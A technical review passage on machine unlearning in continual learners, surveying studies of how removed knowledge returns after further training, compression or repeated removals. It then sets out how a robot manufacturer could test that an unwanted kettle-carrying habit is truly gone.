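Adhikari and colleagues attribute the recovery to later tasks that resembled Task 0, but the network must also have kept some of the old connection between features and labels. The later tasks could improve the features it uses to recognise Task 0's pictures, but without Task 0's labels they couldn't teach it to name the right classes. In the same way, the kettle habit might return when the robot learns to carry a watering can, even if nobody shows it a kettle again.

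### Suppressed knowledge in the weights

In most networks it is hard to see whether removed knowledge is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks simple enough to inspect. Each network learned to detect several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and the researchers could read from the weights how it encoded each clause.

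They removed one clause with three methods. One was gradient ascent. Another trained the network further on the clause, recorded how the weights changed, and applied the opposite change to the original network. This recorded change is called a task vector. The last method distilled the original network into a student using only data without the clause. Kodama and colleagues then trained the edited networks for up to 60 more epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when they could again detect the clause 80 percent of the time:

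| Removal method | Trained on the removed clause | Trained only on other clauses | Difference from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs | 0.002 or less |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs | 0.017 or less |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | Never | About 1 |

The difference is 0 if the weights that encode the clause point in the same direction as before and 1 if the directions are unrelated. Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the encoding, so a small change was enough to restore it.

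After a clause was removed with a task vector, between 91 and 100 percent of the later weight movement, on average, lay along the line of the original removal. Random movement would average about 42 percent for a clause with four inputs. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back along that line or further in the direction of the removal, but the clause became detectable again, so they were presumably moving back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses share features, and that training on the other clauses restores them.

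The student's weights were unrelated to the original model's. Training the student on the full original data, including the removed clause, didn't bring the clause back within 60 epochs. LwU and UniCLUN also use distillation, but they apply it to the old weights, so they may not offer the same protection.

These networks are tiny, but larger ones show similar signs. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reviews studies in which concepts removed from a network reappeared during retraining. It also describes a "stability gap", in which accuracy on old material drops sharply when the training data change and then partly recovers without replay.

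### Harmless training that restores facts

Language models can recover removed facts after training on data that don't contain them. In one earlier experiment, a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence form often contributes more to this recovery than a shared topic, which is the usual explanation.

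Researchers had a model unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU, then tested whether it could still give their full names. They compared two kinds of further training. One used other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and this set contained their full names. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but only for different authors.

To measure similarity of form, they counted the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1. "Where is the medicine?" and "Where is the kettle?" differ by six edits, and the longer has 22 characters, so their similarity is about 0.73. The same-wording questions averaged a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-author questions.

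Training on same-wording questions restored more names than training on same-author questions with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-wording questions restored names within a few updates, while the same-author questions restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but it was much more vulnerable than the other two methods to training on same-wording questions, which restored the names completely.

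Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that topic was the main cause of recovery. Its sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so a single pass through each gave the model different amounts of training. When they used equal numbers of steps and compared the highest recovery for each set, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

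Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into different sentence forms before unlearning. This made relapse less likely, sped up removal and did less damage to other abilities. For a robot, the shape of a movement may play the same role as sentence form. If so, a lesson in carrying laundry quickly could revive the kettle habit more easily than a lesson about kettles that involves no carrying. It might help to include several containers, routes and starting positions in the forget set.

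### Removals that reverse earlier ones

Knowledge can also return without any new lessons. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed three CIFAR-100 classes from a classifier, then another three, then three more. The table follows the first three classes:

| Method | Accuracy after their removal | Accuracy after the next removal | Accuracy on kept classes at the end |
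|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad (a form of gradient ascent) | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.7% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 71.6% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 78.0% |
| SAFER | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.2% |

SCRUB did well here but badly in the language-model tests of Yoon and colleagues. Knowledge that stays removed after further removals may still come back after further training.

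Park and colleagues attribute the reversals to shifts in the boundaries between classes. Each removal moves these boundaries, which can put previously deleted pictures back on the correct side. Their method, SAFER, is meant to keep deleted pictures well away from the boundary by training the network to score the deleted class lower than the best remaining class. A later change of 1 in the deleted class's favour would bring the class back if the gap were 0.5, but would have no visible effect if the gap were 3. SAFER also groups the pictures of each kept class more tightly. Because it works on scores, it may leave the knowledge in the weights, and this experiment included no new tasks that might have revived it.

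Longer sequences of removals can cause plasticity collapse, in which a network gradually loses its ability to forget. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms, one in which later removals become less complete and another in which knowledge removed earlier comes back.

They trace both to removals that repeatedly push the weights in the same directions. Suppose each removal raises a squared loss on one prediction, and each step increases its distance from the old answer by a fraction $\rho$. After $T$ removals the distance has grown by a factor of

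$$(1+\rho)^T.$$

With $\rho=0.05$ and $T=60$, that is about 19. For a model with many weights, the corresponding bound is

$$\lVert A_T\cdots A_1 w\rVert\ge(1+\rho)^T\lVert w\rVert,\qquad A_t=I+M^F_t-\lambda M^R_t.$$

Here $w$ is any change in the shared directions. $M^F_t$ and $M^R_t$ describe how strongly one step on the forget data and the retain data acts in each direction, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the retain data. The bound depends on three assumptions:

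- The removals share a set of directions, and each $A_t$ turns a change within that set into another change within it.
- In those directions, the push from the forget data exceeds the weighted pull from the retain data by at least $\rho$ at every removal.
- The model is linear and trained on a squared loss, or is a network that stays close enough to its starting weights to behave like one.

The retain data can break the second assumption. If the forget push is 0.15 and the retain pull is 0.10, the component grows by 5 percent per removal with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=2$, it shrinks by 5 percent per removal, so about 5 percent of it is left after 60 removals.

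A network stops working if its weights grow without limit. Shi and colleagues argue that training must therefore either make smaller updates in the shared directions, which weakens new removals, or move the weights back, which undoes old ones. This is plausible, but the theorem proves only that the weights grow. They would also grow more slowly with the usual classification loss, whose gradient levels off, than with a squared loss, whose gradient keeps increasing.

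Experiments on Tiny ImageNet support this account. When each request removed a random 1 percent of the training images, all five methods tested got worse over time. After the last request, accuracy on the deleted images was on average about 33 percent higher than after a single request with the same method. When each request removed a whole class, SalUn kept removing new classes fairly well, but most of the classes it removed between requests 35 and 60 later came back. The weight changes also became smaller, as the theory predicts.

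Shi and colleagues overstate the collapse by calling it universal. On CIFAR-100, they excluded cases where a method damaged the whole model or removed almost nothing even on a single request. In a shorter test on models that process images and text, *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, over five removals in a row, later ones only mildly affected earlier ones. One household may never make enough requests for the collapse to matter, but a manufacturer that edits one shared model for thousands of households could reach 60 quickly.

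### When later learning finishes a removal

Vahedifar and colleagues expect later learning to help with removal, because new features should occupy the weights that LwU has reset and ordinary forgetting should gradually erase whatever is left. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. Some results from the UniCLUN experiments fit this view, since accuracy on some deleted classes fell below 1 percent only after the network had learned another task. In the experiments of Adhikari and colleagues, however, later learning brought Task 0 back.

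Both can happen, because networks lose behaviour and stored knowledge at very different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar that allowed six ways of writing each symbol. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but when one of these appeared in the text, the models' internal activity was still almost the same as for a permitted form with the same meaning. This stored knowledge began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

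The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Suppression comes from updates that keep pushing the same way, so their total after $t$ steps is proportional to $\eta t$. The slow loss comes from random variation between batches, which partly cancels out, so its total grows roughly as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to suppress a behaviour is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose the knowledge behind it is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. If suppression takes 100 steps and the loss takes 10,000 at one learning rate, they take 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps at a tenth of that rate.

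Luo and colleagues also changed the loss function so that it stopped suppressing the deleted forms once they were unlikely enough. The stored knowledge faded on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not erasing it. Pulling all weights toward zero made the knowledge fade sooner, while pulling them toward their original values delayed or prevented the fading. This is a problem for continual learners, many of which pull weights toward their original values to protect old skills.

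In a more realistic test, a model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, stopped writing French within 100 steps of the switch. If French returned to the training data before the internal drift set in, the model recovered the ability immediately. After the drift, its ability to relearn French was much weaker.

Relapse therefore seems most likely when training after a removal is brief, uses a low learning rate or keeps the weights near their old values. Overwriting is more plausible after long training that moves the weights far from those values. A robot that learns each new chore from a few demonstrations probably stays in the risky early period for a long time. Relying on drift to overwrite the kettle habit would be a poor strategy anyway, since drift could also overwrite the evacuation routine.

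Luo and colleagues mainly studied training on a narrower range of the same material. When they added new rules, they saw forgetting followed by relearning, but they left studying this for later work. A robot that learns new chores may be closer to the second case.

### Keeping deleted material out of later training

The simplest precaution is to make sure later training doesn't teach the knowledge again. The Task 0 experiment shows that clearing the replay buffer isn't enough by itself, but leaving the examples there would almost certainly bring the knowledge back.

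Teacher models need the same care because they can pass removed knowledge back. LwU trains on each new task while matching the outputs of a frozen earlier copy of the model. After a deletion, it makes a new copy from the edited model and leaves the deleted class out of all later labels and teacher outputs. Vahedifar and colleagues point out that a class the teacher was trained on still affects how it ranks the other classes, even when that class is hidden.

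DER++ stores the network's outputs with its replay examples. Outputs saved before a removal come from a network that still had the deleted knowledge, even when the examples belong to other tasks. The system should probably recompute those outputs after each removal.

A robot's movements have no class label to leave out, so the manufacturer would have to search the replay buffer for any recording in which the robot carries hot liquid quickly or at a tilt, including recordings of the robot's own trips. The manufacturer would also have to discard any teacher model from before the removal.

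### Combining removals with CATA

If removals conflict, a system can store each one separately and combine them carefully. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each removal request, CATA trains a copy of the original model on the data to be removed and records how the weights changed. It then reverses that change, keeps only the largest 30 percent of its entries and stores the result as a task vector.

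For each weight, CATA adds up the stored changes to find the dominant direction. It discards changes in the other direction and averages the rest. Suppose three removals have stored changes of −0.6, −0.2 and +0.5 for the same weight. The sum is −0.3, so CATA drops the +0.5 and averages the other two to get −0.4. It multiplies this by 0.7, the strength used in the experiments, and changes the original weight by −0.28. Plain averaging at the same strength would change it by only −0.07, and all three removals would be weaker.

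In a test on ImageNet, the researchers removed five classes one at a time. With plain averaging, accuracy on the first class removed rose from 0 to 16 percent by the end, and accuracy on the deleted classes rose by an average of 4.8 points after their removal. With CATA, accuracy on the deleted classes did not rise, but accuracy on the kept classes was 54.3 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for plain averaging. On a larger version of CLIP, accuracy on one deleted class rose from 0 to 8 percent.

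CATA can't guarantee that a removal lasts, because a new request may change the dominant direction. If a fourth removal in the example requires a change of +0.4, the sum becomes +0.1. CATA then drops both negative changes and moves the weight by about +0.32, opposite to the direction the first two removals required.

CATA is also hard to combine with continual learning because it rebuilds the edited model from the original weights every time. A robot would lose whatever it had learned since, unless the system also stored those lessons as separate changes. The stored vectors also put private data at risk, because anyone who has one can reverse its sign, add it to the original model and recover part of what the system was meant to forget.

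### Protecting earlier removals with projection

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) introduces COP, a method that prevents later removals from changing how the model responds to data it has already unlearned. Like LwU, COP uses projection, but it projects away from the inputs that the forgotten data produce at each layer.

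Suppose a forgotten question produces the input $(1,0)$ at some layer, and a new removal would change one row of that layer's weights by $(0.3,0.4)$. COP reduces the change to $(0,0.4)$, so the layer's output for $(1,0)$ stays the same, while its output for another input, $(0.6,0.8)$, changes by 0.32. COP applies the same restriction to training on the retain set, which could otherwise bring the forgotten answer back.

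After each request, COP stores the main directions of that request's inputs and doesn't need to keep the forget set. If these directions cover a forgotten example at every layer, and no update has a component along them, the model's output on that example cannot change. In practice the protection is only approximate, because COP stores a limited number of directions, leaves some weights unprojected and uses an optimiser that alters the update after the projection.

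Belieni and colleagues made five removals of two TOFU authors each from a language model with one billion weights. The original model scored 0.60 for general usefulness, and its answers about the forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.83 with the correct ones. These are the scores after the last removal:

| Removal method | Usefulness alone | Usefulness with COP | Overlap alone | Overlap with COP |
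|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Training to refuse | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP clearly protects the rest of the model. Without it, gradient ascent and refusal training had low overlap scores mostly because the models had stopped working. These results are weaker evidence about relapse, since the study used a single random seed and didn't test whether further training could restore the facts.

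COP can also reserve up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left for later changes after eight requests. If a new request produces inputs that lie within the reserved directions, COP can't remove the requested knowledge at that layer. It therefore protects old removals at the risk of weakening new ones, which is one of the two failures that Shi and colleagues describe. In a robot that keeps learning, lessons would also have to avoid changes in the reserved directions, which could make new chores harder to learn.

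### Choosing how to handle each request with FIT

FIT, the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to avoid unnecessary changes in the first place. It handles each request in three steps:

1. **Filtering:** it compares each passage with earlier requests and skips near-duplicates. Before skipping one, it checks whether leaving the passage out changes the model's loss on the request, since "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but contain different private facts.
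2. **Choice of method:** it measures how strongly the loss depends on the request's text. It uses an aggressive method, such as training on random labels, when the dependence is weak, and a gentler form of NPO when it is strong.
3. **Choice of layers:** it switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss changes, and edits only the 25 percent of layers with the largest effect.

Xu and colleagues tested FIT on 300 requests in a row, far more than most studies of language models. Their two main scores compare the edited model with one that never trained on the forget set. A perfect match scores 1, and forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. If the reference model scores 0.40 on the forgotten material and the edited model scores 0.30, the forgetting score is 0.75. The results for Llama-3-8B after all 300 requests were:

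| Version | Forgetting | Retention | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0% |
| FIT without filtering | 0.66 | 0.63 | 55.7% |
| FIT without choosing layers | 0.40 | 0.48 | 55.0% |
| FIT without choosing a method | 0.14 | 0.07 | 14.1% |
| O3 (adapter and detector) | 0.64 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

Choosing a suitable method for each request mattered most. FIT's advantage appeared only over time, since O3 was slightly ahead after 60 requests.

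To test whether removed knowledge comes back, Xu and colleagues trained the edited models on retained text, unrelated text or a mixture, and separately compressed their weights to four bits. FIT had the highest forgetting score after training on the mixture and after compression, but not after training on retained or unrelated text alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights too much ruins the model, but changing them too little leaves the old knowledge easy to recover, so gentle edits alone aren't enough.

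Filtering would be easy to adopt for robots. If ten households report the same kettle habit, the manufacturer should combine the reports into one removal so that it doesn't push the shared weights the same way ten times. Because the kettle examples aren't private, it can also keep them and train the robot to avoid the habit whenever it learns a new chore. That might stop the habit from returning, but the manufacturer should cap the loss on these examples so that it has no effect while the habit is absent. Otherwise every new lesson would become another removal and add to the risk of plasticity collapse.

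## Testing whether the removal worked

Before the robot carries boiling water again, the manufacturer needs to know whether the hurrying habit is gone, whether the other skills still work, whether the habit will return, and whether the robot is safer overall. A good result on one question can hide a bad result on another. For example, gradient ascent left the OpenVLA policy with few safety violations but unable to complete most of its tasks.

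### Is the target gone?

The usual measure is forget accuracy, the share of forget-set examples that the model still handles in the old way. A low score may mean the habit is gone, but a model that has stopped working also scores low, and so does one that has dropped the habit only for the exact scenes and wordings used in the removal. The test therefore has to include kettles, rooms and instructions that were not used in the removal.

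A model that never saw the deleted data may still classify it correctly, so the lowest possible accuracy on that data (the forget accuracy) isn't always the right target. Vahedifar and colleagues retrained a small network on CIFAR-10 without the deleted data. Its forget accuracy was 0 percent when the deleted data was a whole class, 25 percent when it was part of a class, and 92 percent when it was individual images. The network could recognise a deleted picture of a dog because it had learned from thousands of other dog pictures. An unlearning method that lowered the 92 percent to zero would have damaged the model's knowledge of dogs and made the deleted pictures conspicuous.

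A network's mistakes can also reveal that it was edited. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a network retrained without any examples of cars tends to label cars as trucks. An edited network that spreads its guesses evenly over the other classes matches the retrained network's accuracy on cars but makes different mistakes. A test based on the remaining class most similar to the removed one found such differences in leading unlearning methods.

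For a privacy request, the edited model should therefore behave like the retrained one. For the kettle, the manufacturer wants the robot to hurry as little as possible while still getting the water to the table. For the medicine, the test is whether the robot goes to the kitchen drawer.

Testers can measure how far an edited model is from a retrained one by comparing their accuracy, predicted probabilities or weights. The distance means little by itself because two retrained models also differ from each other. An edited model that disagrees with a retrained one on 7 percent of pictures is very close if two retrained models disagree on 6 percent, but not if they disagree on only 1 percent. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) add that a retrained language model might invent an answer to a question about deleted facts. "I don't know" would be better, but it would not match the retrained model and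 could reveal that something had been deleted.

### Was this recording in the training data?

Auditors use membership tests to infer whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores an example by dividing the edited model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four models trained without the deleted data, then taking the logarithm. If the edited model gives 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the score is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A score near zero provides no evidence that the edited model retains the example.

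Auditors usually summarise these scores as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deleted example scores higher than a randomly chosen example the model never used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, as *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

An average can hide individual examples that remain easy to identify, so Vahedifar and colleagues tested each deleted example separately. They trained 16 extra networks, each example appearing in the training data of exactly half, and applied the same removal to all of them. They then measured how well an attacker could tell the edited model from a retrained one. These are the results for single images deleted from a small CIFAR-100 network:

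| Network | Accuracy on deleted images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 69.5% | 0.50 |
| Original | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 74.8% | 0.89 |
| LwU | 95.6% | 0.55 |

By accuracy, SalUn came close to retraining and LwU removed almost nothing. The membership test gave the opposite result. SalUn's network was easier to tell from a retrained one than the original network was, so the edit probably introduced its own detectable change in how the network responds to the deleted images. SalUn did make confident identification rarer. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the attack identified 22 percent of the deleted images in the original network and 3 percent after SalUn. On the touch recordings, every method's AUC was at least 0.20 away from the ideal.

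A good membership score doesn't rule out remaining traces, since a better attack might still find them. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends strong attacks for approximate methods because those methods often lack formal guarantees. The score also doesn't show whether a robot is safe. Li and colleagues' redirect edit repaired the cup-placing policy but left signs that it had trained on the bad demonstrations.

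### Is the rest intact?

Retain accuracy is the share of retained examples that the model still handles correctly. The manufacturer should measure it separately for each important skill, including the evacuation routine. A retain set that has nothing in common with the forget set can hide damage to related skills. If the robot freezes whenever it sees a kettle, it will pass a forget test on carrying kettles and a retain test on folding laundry, but it won't be able to set a table with a kettle on it.

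Hu and colleagues built the BLUR benchmark to expose this problem in language models. In their example, a model that has unlearned biological weapons is asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medically harmless, but Botox is botulinum toxin, so the question belongs partly to both sets.

One test that can be run at scale joins a question about forgotten material to an unrelated one that the model should still answer. The score is the fraction of words in the original model's answer to the unrelated question that the edited model repeats in the same order. For example, repeating six words of a 20-word answer in order would score 0.3.

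Adding a question about the removed material to the prompt more than halved the score on the retained question for all five unlearning methods and all three sets of questions. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.14. For hazardous knowledge, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In one example, an edited model gave a garbled but recognisable account of Euler's theorem when asked only about that. When the prompt also included a question about cloning a virus, its answer contained nothing useful about the theorem.

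These drops probably exaggerate the damage. The comparison doesn't include the original model's score on the joined questions, and in the Euler example the original model also described the theorem differently when asked two questions at once. A fairer test would subtract any drop that occurs without unlearning.

BLUR's multiple-choice test avoids most of this difficulty. Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong answer with a term from the forgotten material, such as the name of a viral protein in an algebra question, and kept the correct answer the same. Accuracy hardly changed for most methods, but for RMU, which alters a model's internal signals, it fell from 61 to 50 percent. A robot maker could run a similar test by leaving a full kettle on the worktop while the robot does other chores.

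### Does it stay gone?

Relearning speed can reveal knowledge that the robot no longer shows. The manufacturer trains a copy of the edited policy on a few forget examples and counts the training steps until the habit appears, then does the same with a policy that never had the habit. If the edited copy needs 10 steps and the other needs 100, much of the old knowledge was probably still there. The comparison is necessary because any robot that can grasp and pour may learn a kettle skill quickly. Slow relearning can also be misleading, since a badly damaged policy learns everything slowly.

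Testers should also train the copy on harmless new material, because later training can restore removed knowledge. In BLUR's Harry Potter test, answers after removal by gradient ascent had an overlap of 0.29 with the original answers. The overlap rose to 0.49 after training on text about the character and to 0.35 after text about wizards and magic, but stayed at 0.29 after meaningless filler. The unequal size of the texts may explain part of the difference, as Yoon and colleagues showed. Hu and colleagues report that every kind of text restored some knowledge, but on questions about famous people, the filler lowered the score for all three methods tested.

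Compression can restore removed knowledge without further training. Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a large model fits on a robot's computer. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the compressed format allows only steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so compression undoes the edit.

Ranjan and Polyzou compressed their edited OpenVLA policies to eight and four bits. The table gives the forgetting score, where higher is better, followed by the rate of safety violations:

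| Method | Before compression | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78; 17% | 76; 19% | 72; 23% |
| SalUn | 89; 12% | 87; 8% | 78; 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 93; 5% | 82; 12% | 80; 16% |
| NPO | 90; 8% | 85; 10% | 82; 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 93; 5% | 91; 6% | 88; 8% |

VLA-Forget held up best under compression, but its violation rate still rose from 5 to 8 percent. Gradient ascent had looked just as safe before compression, but its rate more than tripled afterward. The paper's reported 55 percent reduction in recovery matches the comparison with SalUn at four bits, where VLA-Forget lost 5 points and SalUn lost 11. VLA-Forget's advantage over SSD, which lost 6 points, was much smaller.

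SalUn's violation rate fell after compression even though its forgetting score got worse. The compressed policy may have been less capable overall, but the comparison doesn't include task success after compression. The manufacturer should measure both the violation rate and task success on the exact compressed version it will install.

### Is the whole robot safer?

A policy is only part of a robot, which may also have a safety filter and software for releasing or withdrawing new skills. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on six tasks in robosuite, a robot-arm simulator. A manufacturer would need the same components to release an edited policy, though the study didn't cover unlearning.

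The filter checked every command before the arm carried it out. To test it, the researchers added commands to move too fast, cross the nearest boundary or push down hard. They ran 50 episodes per task with the filter and 50 without:

| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Commands replaced by zeros | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0%; 0% |
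| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0%; 0% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0%; 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0%; 0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0%; 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2%; 0% |

On the five single-arm tasks, the filter cut violations by 98 to 100 percent, mainly by stopping the arm. A keep-out zone was in the middle of the workspace, and the filter replaced the entire command with zeros whenever the gripper was in or near it. On the two-arm task, the filter cut violations by only 35 percent because it monitored just one arm.

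The replaced commands are much stronger evidence that the filter was at fault than the zero success rates, which would not prove it on their own. Success on the single-arm tasks was already zero without the filter, and untrained policies controlled the arm on four of those tasks. On the two-arm task, the drop from 2 percent to zero was a difference of one episode.

The original evaluation recorded violations but not task success, so its results could not have revealed the problem. Its code also gave the filter a fixed position that the arm never occupied. Qin and colleagues recommend running a filter on a movement known to be safe before attacking it with unsafe ones. In the kettle example, the filter should let the arm complete a slow trip with the kettle upright.

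### Releasing and withdrawing versions

Qin and colleagues also built a release gate, which ran each new version and the current one for 30 episodes and accepted the new version if its average reward was no more than 10 percent below the current version's. They trained the two-arm system four times with different random seeds. In each run, they damaged three new versions by adding noise to the weights.

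The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions, which was almost guaranteed because the damage lowered reward by 16 to 36 percent. It also rejected 22.5 percent of the versions the researchers had not damaged. That rate was zero in two runs and 40 and 50 percent in the other two. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse.

Without the gate, reward fell by an average of 14.5 percent when a damaged version went into use. In a separate set of runs, a detector restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. The three it missed were all in one run, where reward dropped by 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4 percent, too little to trigger the detector.

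These thresholds would be far too loose for the kettle. Suppose a safe delivery earns $+1$, a spill earns $-1$, and the current version never spills. If the new version spills on a fraction $p$ of trips, its average reward is $1-2p$. The gate would accept a version that spills on up to 5 percent of trips, and the detector would not react until spills exceeded 7.5 percent. The manufacturer needs a separate limit on spills that good performance elsewhere can't offset.

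Test results can also depend on the random seed. In three runs of the same method, peak success on the two-arm task was 73.3, 23.3 and 70.0 percent. Each peak was the best of 20 rounds of testing, which favours lucky results. A manufacturer that ran two removal methods once each could easily choose the worse one, so it should repeat each removal with several seeds and look at the worst result as well as the average.

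The same method, which switched control among four policies on a fixed schedule, had looked better than its rivals partly because it got ten times as much practice. When Qin and colleagues gave all the practice to one policy, average peak success was 95.0 percent, compared with 3.3 percent when the four policies took turns.

The four policies often inserted the peg and then lost it when control passed to the next policy. Of the episodes that reached the goal, 2.3 percent were still at the goal at the end, compared with 73.4 percent with one policy. A kettle test should likewise continue until the robot has put the kettle down and moved its arm away.

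### How many trials are enough?

If each trip has a chance $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trips is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 trips and no violation, $p$ is 0.00994, so the true rate could still be about 1 percent. For a household that needs 200 kettle trips a year, that would be two violations a year. One violation in the 300 trips would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 trips without a violation.

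The trips also have to be independent. If they come in 30 batches of ten, and all the trips in a batch have the same outcome, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5 percent. Changing the kettle, kitchen, water level and starting position is therefore more useful than repeating the same trip. The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but those may not be independent either. Even if they were, a gate that misses 22 percent of such versions would have a 5 percent chance of stopping all 12.

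Repeated attempts also weaken the test. An edited policy with a true violation rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trips. If the manufacturer tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The manufacturer should count failed attempts and require more trips after each one.

### An acceptance procedure for the kettle

The following procedure combines these tests. Its pass marks are illustrative, and no study has validated it as a whole.

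1. Before editing the policy, the manufacturer writes down the pass marks and measures the old policy on every important skill. It sets aside some kettles, kitchens and instructions for testing only.
2. It tests the edited policy offline in its final compressed form, using the forget, retain and boundary sets. It also confirms that the robot is running the edited weights. The predicted actions should be slow and upright for hot liquids, with no important skill clearly worse than before.
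3. It trains separate copies on a few kettle demonstrations, on carrying laundry and on using a watering can. If the harmless lessons bring the habit back, the removal fails. The manufacturer deletes these copies afterwards.
4. It runs thousands of varied trips in simulation, including chores near a full kettle that don't involve carrying it. This is a cheap way to find failures, but it doesn't replace physical trials.
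5. A physical robot makes 300 varied trips with cold water and the speed filter switched off, so that the test measures the policy. It must never exceed the limits on speed and tilt, and must complete at least 95 percent of the trips. At two minutes each, the trips take ten hours. The robot then repeats a sample with the filter on, and rehearses the evacuation.
6. The manufacturer releases the policy to 500 homes with the filter on. At 200 trips a year per home, they make about 7,500 trips in four weeks. If there are no injuries, the chance of injury per trip is probably below 0.0004, the level at which disabling the skill stopped being worthwhile in the earlier cost example. That result applies to the policy and filter together.

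The old version stays blocked from carrying hot liquid at every stage. If the new version fails, the manufacturer should return to the old one with the block still in place, because removing the block would bring back the habit.

The manufacturer should repeat the whole procedure after each update to the shared model, including updates that have nothing to do with kettles. A robot that learns a new chore at home can't make 300 test trips every time. It could make 20 with cold water, but 20 trips without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 14 percent. That would catch a complete return of the habit but not an occasional one, so the speed filter has to stay on for as long as the robot keeps learning.
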